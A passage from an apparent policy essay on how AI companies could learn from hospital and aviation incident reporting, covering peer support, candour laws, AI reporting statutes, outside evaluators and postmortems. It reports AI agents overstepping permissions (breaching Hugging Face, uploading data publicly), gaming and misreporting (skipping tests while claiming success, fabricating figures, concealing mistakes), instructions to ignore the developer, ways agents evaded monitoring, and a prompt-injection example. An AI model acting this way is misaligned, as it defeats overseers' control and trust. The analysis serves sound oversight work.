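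In another programme, for intensive-care nurses, recorded adverse events fell from 50 to 33. Kyriakeli and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a possible safety gain. It could also mean that staff reported less, particularly since the programme also changed the reporting procedure.

The claim that peer support leads people to report is untested. A 2021 review, *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers*, called for research into whether support programmes improve the disclosure of errors. Kyriakeli and colleagues later found 44 studies, published between January 2021 and July 2026, of how organisations respond to staff after an incident. Forty measured distress or recovery, but none followed staff over time to see whether support or any other response changed how often they reported incidents or near misses. One looked at disclosure to patients, but it examined safety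 culture in general, not peer support. Simms-Ellis and colleagues can't fill this gap because they excluded studies of efforts to change reporting.

Confidentiality makes it harder to test whether peer support increases reporting, but a hospital could still start a programme in some departments before others and compare staff reports with patient charts in each, without knowing who had called. Low use is a larger difficulty. In the second Johns Hopkins survey, 10% of respondents had used RISE. If staff normally report 35% of harmful events, and support doubled that rate for the 10% who used it, the overall rate would rise only to 38.5%. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 harmful events in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might need fewer if the programme's existence also encouraged people who never called to report.

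### Whether support protects staff at patients' expense

Some patient advocates object to the term "second victim" because it seems to excuse staff. The same objection applies to a programme that offers comfort without accountability, because it can make it easier for staff to stay silent. For example, a nurse might tell a supporter that she gave a patient the wrong drug and that nobody else knows. If the supporter keeps the secret, the nurse may feel better, but the patient never learns why he became ill.

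Defenders of peer support can reply that the clinician would probably have told nobody without confidentiality, so the patient has lost nothing. His medical record is still available, and support does not exempt her from discipline. This is a good answer to the worry about lost evidence, but it doesn't address the possibility that comfort removes the guilt that would have led her to confess.

Hospitals can combine staff support with disclosure. Kyriakeli and colleagues describe an organisation that built staff support, family involvement and open disclosure into its incident reviews. Across 19 reviews, it offered staff support in every case, offered disclosure in 17 and carried it out in 15. There are no earlier figures for comparison, and all 19 incidents had already been reported or discovered, so these results don't show whether support leads people to report.

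Staff seem to want practical guidance as well as peer support. In the studies that Simms-Ellis and colleagues reviewed, such guidance, including help with talking to patients and families, was almost as popular as peer support, but it was not among the five kinds of help that staff most often received. A supporter could explain how to report an error and offer to go with a nurse to her manager, without breaking her confidence. Keeping the error confidential is harder to defend if the patient is still in danger, and a programme should tell callers at the start what its supporters will do then.

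### What an AI company would need

It is unclear whether any AI company has a comparable programme for staff involved in an incident, since a company could run one without announcing it. General employee counselling would not be equivalent, because the counsellors may know little about training or testing a model. Johns Hopkins staff also said they did not want general counselling.

The supporters would need to understand the work but have no part in the investigation, the employee's performance review or the decision to release a model. A small team may have nobody who qualifies. The company could recruit supporters from other teams or share them with other companies, but people won't necessarily use a service outside their employer. Kyriakeli and colleagues describe an external programme in which only 11 of the 26 clinicians who applied completed all three sessions.

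Confidentiality would be the hardest part. AI companies have no counterpart to the 2005 Act, so a court could order a supporter to repeat what an engineer had said, even if the company had promised confidentiality. US federal courts protect conversations with licensed psychotherapists, but generally not conversations with colleagues. A company could reduce the risk by keeping no notes, steering conversations away from technical details, and paying for a therapist if an engineer needs to talk about the incident. It would also have to promise in writing that its investigators won't question supporters or search their messages. OpenAI reportedly checked the phones of the three safety researchers it dismissed, so staff might doubt an informal assurance.

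The Granada hospital's practice of contacting everyone involved in a serious event would be worth copying. Of the 47 workers there who showed signs of being second victims, 11 said they had not been able to talk to anyone. But a company can contact the people involved only after it learns of an incident. An engineer who has told nobody about a failure would need to be able to call a supporter without first filing a report, and the supporter would need to know how to help the engineer file one if they decided to.

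## Whether reporting should be voluntary, compulsory or open to outside checks

Legal protection, compensation and peer support make it easier to report a failure, but people and companies can still say nothing. A government can make reporting compulsory, and it can make silence riskier by letting outsiders look for failures. Compulsory reporting has a poor record in American hospitals, which have failed to file most of the reports that states require, often because nobody noticed the harm. The equivalent rules for AI are newer, cover only the worst incidents and rely on companies to judge which of their own failures qualify.

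### The case for each approach

Voluntary reporting works best for near misses. If nobody else saw a pilot's mistake, no law can force the pilot to report it, because nobody could prove a violation. NASA gets such reports by asking for them and keeping names secret. People may also write more freely when reporting is voluntary. An engineer whose report might end up with a prosecutor has good reason to let a lawyer draft it and include only what the law requires. Donald Berwick, an American physician who reviewed patient safety for the British government in 2013, wanted hospitals to tell patients about serious incidents. But he opposed an automatic duty to tell them about every error and near miss, because he expected it to produce defensive paperwork.

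When reporting is voluntary, the least open companies can stay out. If two developers have the same number of failures and only one publishes them, that developer looks worse to customers and loses business. If the law makes both report, neither gains by hiding failures. A legal duty also helps employees who want to disclose an incident, because they no longer have to persuade their managers that disclosure is good for the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

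Neither voluntary nor compulsory reporting helps if the company doesn't know what its own system did. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). A reporting period that began at discovery would not have started until a week after the attack peaked. Outside checks are most valuable in cases like this, because they can find failures that nobody inside the company has noticed.

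Penalties and outside checks also strengthen each other. In the rule used earlier, a company discloses when B + d × S is greater than R. The invented figures for the German wiki were B = 5, R = 30, S = 60 and d = 0.1, which made silence the better choice by 30 to 11. A fine for concealment adds to S. With d still at 0.1, the fine would have to exceed 190, more than three times the existing penalty, to make disclosure the better choice. Without a fine, d would have to exceed about 0.42. With a fine of 40, it would have to exceed only 0.25.

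### England's duty of candour

English law requires healthcare providers to tell patients when something has gone badly wrong. The rule followed a public inquiry, led by the barrister Robert Francis, into years of neglect at Stafford Hospital. It has applied to National Health Service (NHS) bodies since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015. Under this *duty of candour*, a provider has to take four steps:

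1. It decides whether the event is a "notifiable safety incident". The event must have been unintended or unexpected, and a health professional must reasonably think that it caused, or could still cause, death or at least moderate harm.
2. It tells the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, gives a true account of the facts known so far and explains what it will investigate.
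3. It apologises, which the regulations define as expressing sorrow or regret.
4. It confirms all this in writing and later sends the results of the investigation.

The duty of candour applies to the organisation. Francis also wanted to make it a crime for individual staff to obstruct candour, but the government did not adopt that proposal. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be honest with patients, which their regulators enforce.

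The Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers in England, can prosecute those that fail to tell patients, with a maximum fine of £2,500 per offence. The Commission's first prosecution ended in September 2020, almost six years after the duty began. University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust admitted that it had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy, and had not apologised promptly. The court fined it £1,600 and ordered it to pay about £10,800 in costs. Fines of that size can hardly influence a large hospital, although a poor inspection report or bad publicity might.

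There is no reliable national figure for how often providers comply. The Department of Health and Social Care asked the public and health workers about the duty in 2024, and many respondents said that compliance was inconsistent and that some providers treated the duty as a formality. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to respond, so the replies can't show how common the problem is. A better measure would be to check patients' charts for harm and then look for the letters that should have followed.

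The complaint about box-ticking is plausible because an inspector can easily confirm that a letter exists and contains an apology, but will find it much harder to tell whether the hospital left out the most embarrassing fact. Since an expression of regret is enough, a hospital can obey the rule with a letter that a bereaved family finds cold and evasive. The harm threshold also lets a manager avoid the statutory duty to tell anyone by grading the harm as low instead of moderate. Defenders of the duty can fairly reply that the family might otherwise have heard nothing, and that even a stiff letter lets them know there is something to ask about.

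### Reporting to American states

Many American states require hospitals to report serious harm to a state agency. A federal audit, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), estimated that 60% of harmful events among Medicare patients happened in hospitals in states with a reporting system. Only 12% of all events met a state's criteria for a report, and hospitals reported 1%, or about one in twelve of those they were required to report.

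The inspector general thought that hospitals had more often failed to identify the events than chosen not to report events they knew about. In the 2025 study, however, hospitals made only five of 15 required reports about harm they had already recorded. If hospitals record 35% of reportable harm, the same share as for harm in general, and report a third of that, about 12% reaches the authorities. This estimate is rough, because five out of 15 is compatible with a true reporting rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But it suggests that a legal duty to report can fail both because hospitals don't notice harm and because they don't report harm they have recorded.

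Pennsylvania's compulsory system has had more success with near misses, which are supposed to be the weak point of such systems. A 2002 state law requires hospitals to report both events that injured a patient and events that could have but did not. Reports of near misses go to the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that studies reports and has no power to punish hospitals. Reports of injuries go to both the Authority and the state health department, which regulates hospitals. A worker can report a serious event to the Authority anonymously, and the law forbids retaliation.

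The Authority receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year, and well over nine in ten describe events that did no serious harm. A law can therefore produce many near-miss reports, at least when they go to a body that doesn't punish anyone. The totals don't show what share of near misses hospitals report, because nobody knows how many occur. The system also depends on hospital workers telling their employers about events.

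### The AI reporting duties in December 2026

Four sets of rules are usually mentioned together, but only two applied in December 2026. In the table, a near miss "counts" if a company would have to report an event that hurt nobody.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | No. Starts December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Yes, for companies that signed it | Yes, since January 2026 | No. Starts 1 January 2027 |
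| Trigger | Serious harm or disruption linked to a high-risk AI system | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Almost the same as California's |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour notice if lives are in imminent danger |
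| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaking the Act itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
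| Do near misses count? | No | Mostly not | Only some deception | Only some deception |

Sources give different start dates for the reporting duty in Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Jones Walker (2025), a law firm's guide to the draft reporting form, both give 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it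 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has no practical effect until those rules begin.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The code of practice sets the five- and fifteen-day deadlines that The Next Web gives for these reports, and shorter ones for deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Signing the code is voluntary, and European Parliament Research notes that following it does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

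California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

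These definitions leave out many incidents. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and hurt nobody with them, this law would not require the developer to report the theft. Agents that fill a stranger's website would count only if they had deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The public might not learn about a report either, because a clause reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid with the state, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported an incident they already knew about.

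New York's law has a stricter reporting deadline than California's. In California, the clock starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that New York's 72 hours can also start when a company has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York also lets members of the public report incidents, according to IRMI, an insurance-education company, and California has a similar channel.

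The American penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an amendment that cut New York's maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation now costs at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the fine would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. Embarrassment at having broken the law may well matter more than the fine.

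### Who decides that an incident qualifies

Each of these duties depends on the company to recognise a reportable incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI does this. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, user feedback, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, and investigate. The company checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, sends one. This is a sensible procedure, but every step before the report takes place inside the company. If an employee who notices a problem stays silent, the company may never consider whether it has to report it.

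A deadline could encourage that silence. Once an engineer has told a manager about a serious incident, the company has to report it within days or risk breaking the law. A manager who dreads that may hint to staff that some things are better left out of emails. New York's "reasonable belief" test reduces the benefit of incomplete knowledge, but it doesn't help when nobody passed the information on.

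Reporting duties also help protect employees who expose incidents. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the Act. If a company conceals an incident it had to report, these staff can therefore reveal it with legal protection. Their protection is much weaker if the law never required a report. A broader reporting trigger would cover more incidents and protect more people who expose them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution.

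### OpenAI's voluntary procedure

OpenAI introduced its own disclosure procedure on 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after Reuters revealed the German wiki incident. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. According to Fried and Sabin, the safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure. A case that needs a minor investigation takes up to 12 business days. Larger investigations take longer, and this track will generally apply to complex cases that involve other organisations. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree.

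The company published six incidents at the same time:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the information it needed, it made up earnings figures.
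- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between training tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites so that other agents could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of the six appears to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so California would have required a report only if one met its test for dangerous deception. The first two involved concealment or an attempt to escape the developer's instructions, but probably neither made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence for the voluntary approach, because the law probably let it keep this behaviour private and the cases are detailed enough for other developers to look for the same problems.

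OpenAI still decides what counts as misalignment, which track a case belongs on and how long a larger investigation lasts. It can also delay disclosing details for security or legal reasons. The wiki incident that prompted the procedure involved another organisation's website, so a similar case today could well go on the slower track, which has no fixed deadline.

The appeal has a similar weakness because it goes to senior leaders, and OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before journalists revealed it. An employee who loses the appeal has no outside body to turn to under the procedure. But an appeal does create a record that someone objected, which would be embarrassing if the incident came out later. OpenAI calls the framework voluntary, and Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped it would inform shared standards and regulations.

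### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

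OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these agreements. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

An earlier exercise suggests what such access can achieve. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI watched its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring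 months earlier, apparently without success. The outside researchers may have been more persuasive because they could publish their findings, but the Hugging Face breach, which happened in between, may also have prompted the change.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. Bank examiners have legal power to demand records and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR's staff are there by an agreement that Anthropic could presumably let lapse after an unwelcome report. Outside reviews are also limited by their scope, which kept the wiki out of METR's review of the Hugging Face breach.

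Embedded evaluators also need help from employees, who know which logs are worth reading. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR, so some staff may hesitate to help unless the company gives them written permission.

### The White House accord and EU inspections

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. To implement it, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

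An outside auditor could make unreported failures more likely to be discovered, but much depends on how the audit is set up. A company that hires and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and the first auditors will start before standards are settled. An audit of internal controls may also confirm that a reporting procedure exists without testing whether staff use it, much as an inspector can find a candour letter without knowing what it omits. Koch and his co-authors argue more generally that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies police themselves.

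EU officials have stronger powers. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can inspect companies whose AI systems it supervises directly. Officials may enter premises, copy records, seal offices and ask staff to explain documents. They can also order a company to preserve data or give them access to its systems, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if it refuses. An engineer who would never volunteer a report might answer an inspector's direct question. But officials can't use these powers to enter premises outside the EU, where American companies do much of their work.

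### Combining a duty on companies with protected reports

CSET proposes combining several reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could report other incidents voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a channel of their own. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as accident investigators do in transport. CSET made the proposal before California passed SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents, gives the public a reporting channel and protects some employees who report concerns.

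SB 53 has nothing like Pennsylvania's near-miss reports or NASA's promise of confidentiality to people who report their own mistakes. A fuller hybrid would still require companies to report incidents, but under plainer criteria. "An agent entered another organisation's system without permission" is easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", and harder for a worried manager to argue away. Engineers and red-teamers could report near misses and their own errors to a separate body that keeps their names secret and cannot punish them.

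Outside sampling can't replace those individual reports. Suppose evaluators read a random 0.1% of a company's agent runs and recognise any misconduct they see. An incident spread across 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. An incident confined to ten runs has a 1% chance. There would have been less than a 3% chance of finding even one of the 27 altered summaries that OpenAI disclosed. Sampling is good at finding widespread failures like the wiki, but small ones will usually stay hidden unless monitoring software or a person detects them. Sampling would also show roughly what share of failures people report, which no AI company's figures currently do.

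The main difficulty with a hybrid is deciding what to do when both channels cover the same event. If an engineer confidentially reports an incident that the company was required to disclose but didn't, the recipient could protect the engineer by saying nothing, or enforce the law by telling the regulator. NASA avoids much of this conflict by passing reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. That rule would suit AI poorly, because a serious incident may be known only within the company, and the engineer may be the only person willing to reveal it. The recipient could instead tell the regulator what happened without naming the engineer, although the company might guess who it was if the team is small.

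Workload is a more ordinary objection. Large developers run so many agents that a broad duty to report near misses could overwhelm a small agency with trivial cases. Pennsylvania can handle hundreds of thousands of reports because hospitals use standard categories. A sensible compromise would require companies to report each serious incident individually and minor ones as counts by type. Detailed accounts of near misses would be voluntary.

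## How far evidence from hospitals applies to AI companies

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from hospitals, which have several things that AI companies often lack. A hospital usually knows which patient it harmed. Its doctors and nurses hold licences and have a professional duty to be honest with that patient. It has an insurer that can pay, and it keeps a chart in which somebody else can find the mistake. A remedy that depends on one of these may not work at an AI company that lacks it.

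### Four conditions behind the hospital results

The table compares hospitals with a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), a business that uses a model it bought, and a red-teamer who works for neither.

| Condition in hospitals | Frontier developer | Business using a bought-in model | Outside red-teamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable injured person | Sometimes | Usually, if the person is a customer | Rarely, since most tests harm nobody |
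| A licensed professional with a duty to disclose | No | Only in fields such as medicine and law | No |
| An insurer able to pay | Uncertain, but the developer may be able to pay | Often, but the policy may not cover AI failures | Unlikely |
| Records that let others find the error | Yes, but the developer controls them | In part, since the supplier holds the rest | Only the tester's own transcripts |

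Communication-and-resolution programmes work only when the organisation can identify the injured person and talk to them. OpenAI could notify organisations whose systems its agents had entered because it had records of where the agents went. It would have much more trouble finding someone who got a chatbot's bad medical advice from a relative and followed it. A bank that buys a model to assess loan applications is in a position more like a hospital's, because it knows which applicants the model rejected. Most of a red-teamer's findings resemble near misses, so aviation's confidential reporting is a better guide to handling them than hospital compensation.

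Engineers at AI companies don't have professional licences, but this may matter less than it seems. A regulator can discipline a dishonest doctor but not a dishonest engineer, so engineers have a weaker duty to speak. However, American hospitals told patients about only a third of the harm despite their staff's professional duties. Engineers also have one less reason to fear confessing than nurses do, because they have no licence to lose. Nobody knows whether the weaker duty or the reduced fear has the larger effect.

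Insurance is a more serious difference because hospitals' errors are mostly separate events, while one AI failure can injure many people at once. The median payment in the Massachusetts hospital programme was $75,000. If a faulty update injured 10,000 people and each received that amount, the payments would total $750 million. An insurer that covered many businesses using the same model could receive all their claims in the same month.

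### Several firms, many users and detailed logs

When a nurse gives the wrong drug, one hospital usually employs the nurse, stocks the drug and keeps the chart. An AI failure can involve a model's developer, a company that built an agent with the model and a business that runs the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads malicious instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have failed to filter out such instructions, and the business may have let the agent visit unsafe sites. Each can reasonably think the other should report the failure, much as some hospital staff seem to have left reports to their colleagues.

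Competition gives AI companies another reason not to report failures. A report about a wrong dose contains little that a competing hospital could use, but a full account of an agent's failure might show competitors how its developer trains models. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, write that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures for commercial and reputational reasons. The claim is plausible, but they did not measure it.

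Some AI failures involve no individual mistake that anyone could admit. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Protecting staff who admit errors would not have revealed the problem sooner, because nobody knew they had made an error.

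A failure that affects many users is easier to discover but also more expensive to admit. Suppose each affected user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising the failure and making it public. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) if the failure affects 50 users, and more than 99% if it affects 5,000. In the larger case, d in the disclosure rule is close to 1, so silence offers little protection. But R is also higher, because each user is a possible claimant. Hospital studies mostly concern one error and one patient, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

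Detailed logs could make it harder for an engineer to hide a mistake than for a nurse. If nobody saw the nurse give the wrong dose, the chart may contain only what she wrote, while an agent's logs can record every command it ran. So d may be higher inside the company, but outsiders benefit only if the company shows them the logs. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive records such as a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem. They recommend that developers and the businesses deploying their agents keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

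### Models that leave out or misstate their own errors

People who supervise AI agents often learn what an agent did from the agent's own summary, as hospital staff would if a drug pump wrote its own entries in patients' charts. Suppose a coding agent works for six hours and tells an engineer that its program passed every test, when it skipped the tests that would have failed. The engineer doesn't report the failure because she doesn't know about it, so fear, shame and long forms don't explain her silence.

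Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that cheated in much this way during an evaluation. The agent wrote its plan to skip the tests in its chain of thought, where a human reader could have caught it. But they also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found in an experiment that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer that trains its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning may therefore destroy the best evidence of their errors. OpenAI's six published incidents include models in training that tried to conceal mistakes. These cases are reason enough to plan for the problem, but we can't infer from them how common it is in ordinary use.

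Even occasional concealment could outweigh a large improvement in how willing people are to report. Let q be the chance that an agent reveals its own error, and m the chance that monitoring software catches the error independently. The engineer then learns of it with probability

1 − (1 − q) × (1 − m)

The values below are invented, and the engineer reports 80% of the errors she knows about.

| Agent | q | m | Errors the engineer learns of | Errors she reports |
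|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candid | 0.6 | 0.3 | 72% | 58% |
| Mostly evasive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 37% | 30% |

If the company with the evasive agent removed every reason for its engineer to stay silent, she would report 37% of errors, still far fewer than with the candid agent. The calculation is optimistic, because a model that misleads its user may also mislead the monitor. Immunity, apology laws and peer support can't fix this. The company needs monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's account, and logs that the agent can't edit.

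### Blameless postmortems

Software operations, the work of keeping online services running, are a closer comparison to AI companies than hospitals are. The people are engineers, the failures are in computer systems, and logs record much of what happened. After a serious failure, many software companies write a *postmortem*, an account of what happened, why, and what the company will change. In a *blameless* postmortem, the company looks for causes without assigning fault.

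Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces blameless postmortems to healthcare and aviation. The online marketplace Etsy (2013) describes its version as a form of just culture and draws on Sidney Dekker's criticism of hunting for "bad apples". Etsy says that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers understand less about how people really work and the same failure happens again. Software companies borrowed the idea from the industries whose results we are trying to apply. They may also view those industries too favorably, since fear of consequences is still the barrier to reporting that hospital staff mention most.

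The process at Google runs roughly as follows:

1. A team checks whether the incident meets criteria set in advance, such as any loss of data, an outage above a certain length, or a failure that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a postmortem.
2. The people involved write a draft together. It assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.
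3. Senior engineers check whether the draft finds a deep enough cause and gives the repairs the right priority.
4. The team shares the finished document widely within the company and adds it to a collection of past incidents.

Google also tries to reward candour. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how a release of his had brought down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Thousands of colleagues applauded him, and he received two small bonuses. Such rewards raise B in the rule for when a person reports, while most hospital remedies only lower R. However, other people would have noticed the outage anyway, so the story is weak evidence about mistakes that an engineer could have kept secret.

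There is little evidence that postmortems work. Google says "with confidence" that they have reduced its outages, but gives no figures. *Generative organizational culture*, from Google Cloud's research programme DORA, reports that software teams with a high-trust culture perform better, and recommends blameless postmortems as a way to build one. DORA asks survey respondents whether their team punishes people who bring bad news, but the outcome it measures is performance, not the share of failures that people report. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 studies and found that psychological safety was associated with productivity, software quality and better communication. It found only limited evidence that the practices meant to strengthen psychological safety are effective or last. The evidence from nursing is limited in much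 the same way. Better teams report more errors, but few researchers have tried to change a team and measure the result.

Many engineers don't write postmortems. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers at a national space research centre, where a failure can end a mission. None described a formal process for learning from failures. Eight said that documenting lessons was informal and left to the individual, and one said that a failure "completely stays in the team". Junior staff went to the most experienced engineer for help, and that engineer admitted that "failures are made again and again". Five engineers in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry described similar practices.

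The main obstacles at the centre were lack of time, staff turnover and scattered documents, which supports the view that people stay silent because of how their organisation works more than because of fear. But the interviewer was a summer intern whose supervisors worked at the centre and were among the ten people interviewed. An engineer who was afraid of the centre's managers might well have complained about the paperwork instead of admitting that fear.

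Companies usually keep their postmortems internal because competitors, attackers and people who want to sue could use them. Some companies publish theirs, and Google's engineers discuss other firms' postmortems as well as their own. But circulating a postmortem widely weakens the legal protections that Schwarcz and colleagues studied in cyberattack investigations. An AI company that fears lawsuits over its agents may therefore let few of its engineers read its postmortems.

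A postmortem also starts only once somebody knows about the failure, and an agent posting on an obscure website may not set off alarms the way an outage does. AI companies could adapt the method by deciding in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system. With that rule, OpenAI could have reviewed the German wiki incident without first deciding whether it was a security breach or a research finding.

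### AI errors in hospitals

Hospitals now use AI, so we can see how a mature reporting system handles AI failures. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023.

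Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, which conflicts with their table, where the four most-reported product types make up 82%. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be safe, little used or badly monitored, and the makers of the most-reported products may report problems more diligently.

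Reports about AI devices also leave out more than reports about other devices.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Near misses seem rare in these reports. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Of these, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses, though some of the rest may describe malfunctions that hurt nobody. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, well over nine in ten reports describe events that did no serious harm. One difference is that American clinicians can report device problems to the FDA but don't have to, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory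 databases of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Some failures never produce a report because no single case looks wrong. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. Each prediction could be reasonable on its own, so no doctor who sees a few patients would notice the fault. To find it, somebody has to compare the predictions with the results for the whole group.

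Companies sometimes report a failure even when they are unsure of its cause. In one case, an AI-assisted heart test missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues regard this as over-reporting, but requiring companies to report before they are sure of the cause may be worth a few such errors.

A second source of evidence is the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system, whose staff use two general-purpose chatbots for clinical work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that 79 of 135 prompts staff had shared with each other were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The inspectors searched the VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

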